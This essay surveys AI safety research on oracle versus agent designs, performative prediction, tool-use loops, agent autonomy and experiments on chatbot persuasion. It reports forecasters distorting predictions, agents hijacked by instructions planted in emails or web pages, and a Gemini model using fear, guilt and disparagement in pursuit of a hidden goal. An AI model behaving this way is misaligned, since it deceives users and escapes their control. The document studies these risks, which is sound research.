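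A defender of the proposal took the objection to mean that an oracle is as much an agent as any other system unless people ignore its answers completely. The defender rejected this and proposed testing whether a system's outputs depend on how people are likely to respond. A powerful agent is worrying because its outputs are selected to bring about an outcome even if people try to prevent it, so they have to change when people's likely responses change. An oracle that works as intended, like the tide table, gives the true answer however anyone will respond. The flattering chatbot fails the test because its answers depend on how people are likely to react.

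The test is enough to reject the general principle, but requests for plans are harder to judge. Suppose a campaign manager asks which message would keep the most opposing voters at home. A truthful answer is text selected for its consequences, although the manager set that criterion by asking the question, and the system has no stake in the election. The defender accepted that people could get more agency out of an oracle by asking it for plans or by connecting it to the world in a feedback loop, and thought the loop far more dangerous. The other side replied that people would use the answers very directly, for instance by asking what code to put in a robot and then installing it.

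It seems best to say that the oracle is not an agent, but that an oracle and a user who follows its plans can together do much of what an agent does. The distinction still matters for safety, because pursuit of the goal ends when the user stops asking for plans, but it offers no protection from a user with bad aims.

A critic in the same thread thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that grades chess moves becomes a chess player, with no change to its code, once somebody plays the moves it grades highest. A system that predicts agents well must also learn how agents get what they want, perhaps including how to evade safeguards. And several models of the world might fit all the data but give different answers to questions nobody can check, so the system would have a choice between them that people couldn't monitor.

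The defender replied that agency comes in degrees and depends on what training rewards. A system rewarded for a company's share price, after years of constant interaction with the world, would almost certainly be a powerful agent. A system scored only on its outputs, not on their effects, is much less likely to become one. The critic agreed that the proposed measures probably all reduce agency, but doubted that they would still work in systems with superhuman capabilities. Another comment suggested that if the less agentic methods need much more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra computing power might bring back some of the agency. Working out the net effect might take experiments.

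### What LawZero has proved since

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop such systems, has since worked on a mathematical version of the safety argument. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a predictor *disinterested* if it has no stake in the effects of its predictions. They name flattery as a present-day example of misalignment and object that training on human feedback rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators. They propose *consequence-invariant* training instead, which may penalise the predictor for assigning the wrong probability to a future event but must never reward it for what happens after people use its predictions. Developers may not even choose between saved versions of the model by comparing their errors after deployment.

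The training data must also separate facts from assertions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company has stated that its product is safe. The data records that the company made this statement on a certain date, and the predictor has to estimate whether the product is safe. Any agency belongs in a *scaffold*, ordinary code around the predictor that people can inspect. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to compare the risk of a specified harm with and without the release. If the answer would add too much risk, the scaffold releases nothing.

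The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training begins, some share of the possible predictors at each level of training error is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase any of them. To take invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards causing harm. They don't measure either quantity, so how reassuring the theorem is depends on those two arguments.

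The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, malicious instructions hidden in the input, or the safety of agents built around the predictor. It offers no protection against harms that a single wrong prediction could easily cause, such as a patient's death from a confident error about a drug dose.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a predictor with no stake in an outcome can change it when people act on its predictions. Some predictions come true because people act on them, which makes them *self-fulfilling*, and others fail for the same reason. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast could influence an outcome and still be correct (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability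 of Performative, Social Events*).

Perdomo and colleagues gave the subject its modern form in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*. They treat the data as something that depends on the model in use. Write D(f) for the distribution of the data once people have responded to model f. The model is *performatively stable* if no available alternative h would predict that data better:

average error of f on D(f) ≤ average error of h on D(f), for every h

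A developer who deployed f, collected new data and trained again would have no reason to change the model. But retraining compares all models on the data that resulted from deploying f, and deploying another model might have led to data that was easier to predict. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that results from its own deployment.

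Consider a bank whose depositors read a published forecast of its failure. Suppose that a forecast p makes the true probability of failure

0.05 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³)

If the forecast is zero, the bank still has a 5% chance of failing for ordinary reasons. As the forecast rises, more depositors withdraw their money, and the true probability climbs slowly at first, fastest around 50% and slowly again near the top. A forecast comes true, in the relevant sense, if the formula returns the same p. Setting the two equal and factorising gives

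(p − 0.5)(−1.8p² + 1.8p − 0.1) = 0

with solutions at about 5.9%, 50% and 94.1%. Each of these forecasts is performatively stable. To compare their accuracy, count failure as 1 and survival as 0, and take the expected squared difference between forecast and outcome. For a forecast that comes true, this equals p(1 − p).

| Published forecast | True probability once published | Expected squared error |
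|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 5.1% | 0.049 |
| 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.056 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 94.1% | 94.1% | 0.056 |
| 98.6% | 94.9% | 0.049 |

The forecasts of 5.9% and 94.1% are equally accurate, so accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a calm bank to a ruined one. The forecaster would be honest in either case.

The 50% forecast also comes true, yet its expected error is higher than that of any other forecast from 0 to 100%. Perdomo proved that this can happen quite generally. Predictions that influence outcomes and still match them always exist, and algorithms can find them efficiently. But these predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest error of all the options.

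Forecasts of 1.4% and 98.6% are false, but they have the lowest expected errors. Understating the risk calms depositors a little more, which makes the bank's survival easier to predict. A model rewarded for its accuracy after publication would therefore learn to distort its forecasts. Kenton and colleagues had already warned that a badly designed training process could encourage predictions that make the world easier to predict. Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive, but it doesn't settle whether to publish 5.9% or 94.1%.

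Chance may instead determine how many banks fail. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers optimise a model and its deployment then shifts the data. With a series of similar banks, a first forecast of 40% would produce a failure rate of 36.7%. Correcting the forecast to 36.7% would lower the rate to 32.4%, and further corrections would bring it down to 5.9%. If the first forecast were 60%, the same process would raise the rate to 94.1%. A forecaster who started at 60% and honestly corrected every error would therefore cause most of the banks to fail without choosing to.

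### Choosing between forecasts that would all come true

The counterfactual questions proposed in 2025 avoid the choice because they are about what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the answer is no longer in that situation. If the bank would have a 10% chance of failing without a published forecast, the counterfactual answer is 10%, but publishing that answer would lower the true probability to about 7.5%.

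In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead require that a published forecast still be the predictor's answer after accounting for the effect of publishing it. If several forecasts qualify, the scaffold selects one by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a preference for less harm. For the bank, that means publishing 5.9%, and few depositors would object. But the scaffold is still selecting text for its consequences, although it does so openly and under a rule that people wrote, which is better than a hidden choice. The selection would be much more contentious if it were between two election forecasts that would each come true if published but favoured different candidates.

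People consult an oracle to be influenced by it, so Heitzig would keep the influence but remove the oracle's choice among self-fulfilling answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer too. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each turn out to be correct if announced. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed mathematical rule. The rule picks the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on the set or on any part of it.

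If the answer must also be an unbroken range, and announcing a range never causes a reaction that no single value in it would cause, the bank's range runs from the probability with no forecast to the value that repeated correction would reach. With a starting point of 10%, the oracle would report 5.9% to 10%, and with a starting point of 60%, it would report 60% to 94.1%. The rule leaves the system no choice of answer, but it doesn't steer the bank away from ruin. Heitzig also describes a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value. Its answer for the bank would have to contain both 5.9% and 94.1%, which would make it of little use to depositors.

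If a million depositors separately ask one chatbot whether their money is safe and get much the same reply, the bank faces the same danger as it would from a published forecast, even though nobody decided to issue one.

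## When the output is read by a program instead of a person

A depositor who asks a chatbot about their bank still has to decide whether to withdraw the money. Suppose the bank connects the same chatbot to its payment system, so that a line of its output can empty an account. The model is the same and still produces only text, but nobody has to read that text before the money moves. "Text-only" describes how a model is deployed, so whoever controls the connection can remove the restriction without changing the model.

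### How a line of text moves money

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes tool use as a loop between a model and an ordinary program. Here is a simplified version for an online shop, where a customer complains that order 1182 never arrived:

1. The shop's program sends the model the complaint, along with written descriptions of two tools, one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds.
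2. The model generates `{"tool": "look_up", "order": 1182}`.
3. The program recognises the format, searches the shop's database and adds the result to the conversation as more text: `{"status": "lost", "paid": 40}`.
4. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model, which generates `{"tool": "refund", "order": 1182, "amount": 40}`.
5. The program transfers £40, adds a line recording the transfer and sends the conversation back again.
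6. The model generates "We have refunded your £40." This line names no tool, so the program shows it to the customer and the loop ends.

In each of steps 2, 4 and 6, the model produces one token after another. If the program had displayed the refund line instead of carrying it out, the customer would have seen oddly punctuated text and received no money. Even the tool descriptions reach the model as text. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that they go into the system prompt, in a syntax the company has trained the model on.

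Anthropic's guide states that "the model never runs anything on its own". This is true, but how reassuring it is depends on the program that reads the output. If the model wrote 400 instead of 40, a clerk would probably notice, but a program that transfers whatever amount it finds would not. The programmer can add a check that compares the amount with the price paid, and OpenAI advises programmers not to make the model fill in values their own code already knows. But the programmer has to think of each check in advance, so the program can miss an unforeseen mistake that a clerk might catch.

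Both the model and the program that reads its output matter. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* includes an early list of reasons why Amazon's voice assistant lagged behind chatbots. One was that language models produce words rather than commands, and nobody knew how to translate the words into commands reliably. Developers have since trained models to write in formats that programs can parse. Anthropic optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with standard tools for running commands, editing files and controlling a browser, and reports that Claude uses these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Some models therefore make much better agents than others. The training changes which text a model produces, but the output is still text.

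### Code nobody reads, and text that trains other models

A program is also the only reader that understands the output when someone copies code from a chat window and runs it without being able to read it. A user who would reject the advice "delete your photographs" may run a script for freeing up disk space that deletes them. If the script fails, the user copies the error message into the chat and runs the corrected version, doing by hand what the shop's program did automatically. The only remaining human safeguards are that copying is slow and that the user might become suspicious.

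Training programs also read text. They adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the training text more probable, whether or not anyone believes it. Suppose a chatbot invents an interaction between two drugs, a user posts the answer on a forum, and a company later collects the forum as training data. The company's next model may become slightly more likely to repeat the false claim to people who never saw the forum. One post among billions will usually make no noticeable difference. The effect could be much larger if a developer trained a model mostly on another model's answers, because the same faults would recur throughout the data.

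A language model could influence how a robot moves without being connected to it, if the model's output is used to train the robot. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, expects robotics researchers to use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, to generate simulated environments and training data.

### Robots that follow text

Google had already used a language model to direct a robot when Smith wrote, in his 2023 essay on Noahpinion, that a model can "tell" a human to do things but that "there's really no way" it can tell a robot. Google's SayCan system, built in 2022, used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, and other software turned each step into movements, as Williams recounts. In 2023, Google's researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000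 robot demonstrations. The resulting system, RT-2, produced a sequence of numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper.

General-purpose models can now control robots without being converted in this way. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised ten tasks five times each and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. Ten new runs for each task then started from copies of those files, each in an unfamiliar room, so text from earlier runs guided later ones. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. The models did far worse at household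 chores. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

Results on physical robots are lower but rising fast. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports a test by the robotics company XDOF, which repeated each of 16 tasks 30 times with a two-armed robot. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% success, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done before in that test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which tracks several robot benchmarks, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots, although most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

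A robot that follows text now seems like a plausible design. Its physical danger is currently limited mostly by clumsiness and delay. Williams found that GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which is too slow for most robotics tasks and presumably for most harmful acts that require quick reactions. Both limits are shrinking, and neither is caused by the model producing text.

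What a model can do also depends on how it is connected to the machine. In robot tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. A developer who sees a model fail with one interface has therefore learned little about what it could do with a better one.

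### Why developers connect models to tools

The idea of keeping AI to an advisory role is older than chatbots. Karnofsky (2012) proposed it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* while helping to run GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He distinguished "agent" AI from "tool" AI, by which he meant an entire system that informs people and leaves the acting to them. This is almost the reverse of a model that uses tools. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or reject.

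In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The tool then displays that action, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky observed that programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it in nearly all modern software, so they could choose the safer option of displaying the action. He thought that a very intelligent tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

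Even if one programmer leaves out the step that carries out the action, another can include it. Karnofsky considered whether people might build agents in a race for power. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe design, so security measures would have to stop them. His reply doesn't cover people with much more ordinary motives than power, such as a shop owner who connects a model to the refund system and may think of it as buying better software.

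In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that such motives would make advisory systems unstable. People want results, and advice is only a means to them. A human check also limits how fast any process can run. Suppose a model takes 30 minutes to draft a report and a person takes 30 minutes to check it. Even an infinitely fast model would only halve the total time. If the model's share falls to one minute, removing the check cuts the total from 31 minutes to one. The owner of a better model therefore has more to gain from removing the check, and Gwern expected some owners to do so even when the agent was inferior in other respects.

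Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do whatever a tool can by choosing not to act, and it can do better when acting helps, for instance by choosing which data to collect. Similarly, a model that can run its own code sees the actual error message instead of having to predict it. The argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend being made into an agent. If asked for the cheapest way to answer 10,000 customer letters, an honest system could reply that the company should connect it to the mailbox.

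The economic argument has held up well. Casper and colleagues found 67 agents that were available in 2024, about half of which had launched in the second half of that year. (The later index by Staufer and colleagues is shorter because it examines the most widely used agents in more depth.) Use has since grown quickly. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June for Codex, the company's agent for programming and office work. By late August the figure was 20 million, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The article also reports that OpenAI has merged Codex into ChatGPT, so people can now chat with a model and hand work to an agent in the same product.

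Twenty million is still a small fraction of the people who use AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and contractors, found that adoption was lower and less even outside the company than inside it. It also found that more than 10% of Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week, and few of those users can have been reading every command.

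### When anyone can download the model

A company that keeps its model on its own servers has some control over these connections. It can restrict users to a chat window, watch for automated use and close accounts. Its control is weaker if it sells access to programmers, because their software can extract commands from ordinary prose. Some programmers apparently do this, since Anthropic advises them in its guide to use a tool call instead of writing a search pattern to pull a decision out of the model's text.

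Once a company publishes the weights, it loses even that control. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, write the loop and train the model further on whatever format the loop requires. They may not need to write the loop, since the developers of 33 of the 67 agents that Casper and colleagues catalogued had released their code. The original company can't see these uses or recall the file. If it describes the model as text-only at release, it is at best predicting what strangers will do with it.

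The developer's real choice therefore comes before it publishes the model's weights. A company that plans to release them has reason to test the model with good tools attached, even if its own product won't include any.

### Could people keep a rule against tools?

Someone who thinks text is nearly harmless can accept all of this and reply that it shows agents are dangerous. The refund line did nothing until the shop's program carried it out. On this view, people should restrict the connections between models and other programs, and keep using text-only systems freely.

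The reply is sound for a single organisation. A clinic can install a chat window without connecting it to any other software, and OpenAI lets programmers forbid tool calls with one setting. The clinic has to keep the restriction when someone later asks for automatic prescriptions, but organisations routinely keep rules like that.

A rule for everybody is harder to keep, but Steve, a forum contributor, made the case for trying in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He proposed that artificial general intelligence be allowed only to put pixels on a screen. In reply to Gwern, he argued that unsafe designs will always tempt people, whatever safe designs researchers invent, so society must at some point agree to forbid something. He preferred a simple rule that outside auditors could verify to a blurred line between acceptable and unacceptable agents. He assumed that researchers would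 first have made the systems honest, and he would have allowed narrow robots and automated systems.

Steve also expected the rule to put a higher technical barrier in front of the most dangerous systems, though he admitted that its height was hard to judge. For language models the barrier has turned out to be low, because the loop is a short program. His rule also restricts what the system puts on the screen but not who or what reads it, and software that controls a desktop can read pixels. Commenters objected that people who remain technically in the loop may make little practical difference, and that a company could defend each upgrade as still being narrow AI. In 2022 Steve added a note saying that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. His point about auditing still has some force, because an inspector can check which tools a company has connected to its own model,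 even if nobody can check what every customer does with the text.

Delaying agents might also be risky. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, another forum post, considers restricting agents while promoting language models as tools, but argues that people will build agents anyway. Those agents would inherit all the planning ability that language models had gained in the meantime. The post suggests it might be better to speed up research on agents so that they arrive while models are weaker. This would be bad advice if the restriction could last long enough for people to make agents safe.

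Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw the line elsewhere. They would allow systems to use tools but would not build systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. Their argument is that people face more risk as they give up more control, which they set out as a scale:

| What the program does with the model's output | What people still control |
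|---|---|
| Displays it | Everything the program does |
| Uses it to choose between two paths | How each path works |
| Runs a function with the details the model supplied | Which functions run |
| Lets it decide which step comes next and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Runs new code that the model wrote | Nothing |

This proposal fits current products better than a ban on tools would, and it would not restrict the shop's refund assistant. Mitchell and colleagues base it on a review of products, surveys and earlier research, so it rests on an argument about where control goes rather than on accident data.

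The scale's third and fifth rows can overlap. A program that runs a single function with details the model supplied belongs in the third row. But one of the standard tools in Anthropic's guide runs shell commands, meaning any instruction a person could type at a command line. If the function is the shell, those details can be an entire new program, which belongs in the fifth row. Much therefore depends on the words "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent is tightly constrained in a sealed environment with copies of a few files and no network, but hardly constrained on a laptop full of saved passwords. In practice, the proposal would have to regulate what each tool can reach. A company can do this for its own agents, but nobody can do it for every copy of a downloaded model.

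Agents well below full autonomy can also cause serious harm. Mitchell and colleagues warn of "hijacking", in which an outsider instructs an agent to leak confidential information. This is possible because the loop returns tool results to the model as text, and a web page or an email can contain text that looks like an instruction. Even an agent that can only read and send email could be made to forward a private message to a stranger.

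## How much a conversation changes what people believe and do

To cause harm, a text-only system has to change what somebody believes or does, whereas an agent can do damage without a human reader, for example by forwarding a private email. Sceptics such as Smith, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to resist being persuaded. Researchers have since tested how persuasive chatbots are in experiments, most of them about politics, with well over 100,000 participants.

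These experiments measure how much a chatbot can change what people believe and do, not how much harm it causes. Chatbots have talked people both into and out of believing conspiracy theories. A system that can persuade people to donate to a children's charity could presumably persuade them to give money to a fraud, but researchers cannot ethically test this.

### What ten minutes of conversation can do

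*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between this group's average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation, and it averaged 9.4 points across the conditions tested. This average doesn't show how many people changed sides, because it could result from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot.

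The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in the United States. The benefit of conversation may therefore depend on the model, the issue or the form of the exchange.

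Conversations with a language model can change which candidate people prefer, though they might hold that preference more firmly than an opinion about policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates during the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video adverts typically do. In all three countries they moved potential voters towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to a real campaign.

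### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Larger models and arguments tailored to each person, two commonly feared sources of persuasive power, had modest effects in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Their data suggest that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from tailoring.

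Later stages of training mattered more, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently by OpenAI after the initial stage, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. The researchers also used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small downloadable Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign with a modest budget could do the same, whatever restrictions the largest companies place on their own chatbots.

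The model's instructions also made a difference. Of the eight tested, telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. That simple instruction did better than two techniques that psychologists and campaigners favour: recasting an issue in the listener's own moral terms, and "deep canvassing", which relies on listening and sharing experiences.

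Telling a model to supply facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same instruction in the United States and measured the change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side. The instruction increased the effect of Claude and Grok but reduced GPT-5's from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0.

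### Against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots are more persuasive than people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants who were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

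| Persuader | Effect on agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI outperformed the elite debaters by 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by one point, which could easily be chance. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

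The contest favoured the AI in some ways. Canvassers normally talk to people face to face, but here they had to type. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Everyone was also talking to a stranger, and a doctor or an old friend may well be more persuasive than a champion debater or a chatbot.

### Why speed and length mattered

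The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The AI therefore seems to have won by delivering more material, since its arguments were no more effective once it had to write at a human pace. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants then rated the AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

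The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase that implies a total of about five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, so each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive on average. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues list several ways a large number of claims might persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader, or people might take quantity as a sign of a strong case.

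Chen and colleagues offer some evidence against the emphasis on facts. They had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies and found that heavy use of named sources and numbers was not clearly associated with larger changes of opinion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association. However, the ratings measured how prominent the evidence was, not the number of claims, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest an action to someone who already agrees.

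Restricting a system to text doesn't reduce this advantage, because the system can still write quickly and at length. A developer could probably remove the advantage by making the chatbot slow and brief, but few users would choose that product.

### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments. They used a model with web search and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies for their predicted effect on opinion made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate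 claims by 2.2 percentage points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. One possible explanation for the falsehoods is that a model that has to produce many facts runs short of true ones.

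Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This weakens the argument that people check what they read, though participants in a paid chat of about 14 minutes had little reason to look anything up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the quality of the information depended heavily on which model people talked to.

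In a commentary on the election experiments that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that a model explicitly told to be truthful can still spread uneven inaccuracies, because it has more information about some subjects than others.

### From opinions to actions

People often hold an opinion and do nothing about it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. Signing required them to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes increased the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (8,000 participants) and by 19.7 in the second (9,950). In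 the first experiment, people also donated about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation after the conversation.

The models that changed opinions the most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither differs reliably from zero, but with so few points to compare, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5 in the first experiment or 0.8 in the second.

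The results for individual strategies are further evidence that changing people's opinions and getting them to act are separate effects. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model combine all the strategies, including emotional appeals and making a concrete plan to act, increased it the most, by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. A chatbot could therefore increase turnout at a protest without changing anyone's opinion, and a study that measured only opinions would miss the effect.

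Hackenburg and colleagues also tested donations in their contest between AI and professionals. They gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

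This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at getting people to act against their own interest. It doesn't refute the prediction, because the stake was £1 and they already considered £20 too small. A small gift to a children's charity also isn't clearly against the donor's interest, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment with people's savings.

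Most of the effect also wears off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new bonus, and neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave away. An effect that fades within months can still matter a great deal if the conversation takes place the night before an election or a bank transfer.

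### Manipulative tactics and whether they work

Supplying facts, even unreliable ones, differs from frightening people or making them feel guilty. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied such tactics at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They use "manipulation" in its usual sense, without Kenton and colleagues' condition that the manipulation benefit the system. In their experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements.

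One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro instructed to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative tactics. A second group talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but was warned not to deceive and was not told to manipulate. A third group read cards that argued for one side. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies to the first group and 8.8% of its replies to the second. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and disparaging other groups of people.

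More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed more opinions than the cards did, and the two did not differ significantly. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already held, but no better at reversing them or at getting people to stake their own bonus. In the supplement task, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's opinions. People tended to change their minds less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups. The researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so these associations don't establish cause. For example, a model might appeal to guilt only after its other arguments have failed.

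Counting manipulative phrases is therefore different from measuring changes in belief, and a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other. The 8.8% also matters in itself, because the model used these tactics when it was given only a goal. The manipulation was not entirely unprompted, however, since the researchers supplied that goal.

### Getting anyone to listen

Nearly all of these experiments paid their participants. Those in the 2025 experiments could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, so they probably weren't staying only for the money. Still, they had volunteered for a study, whereas a voter at home can close the window. The actions also took little effort. Signing a petition takes a minute, and nobody had to change their diet, vote or doctor. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge both limits in their papers.

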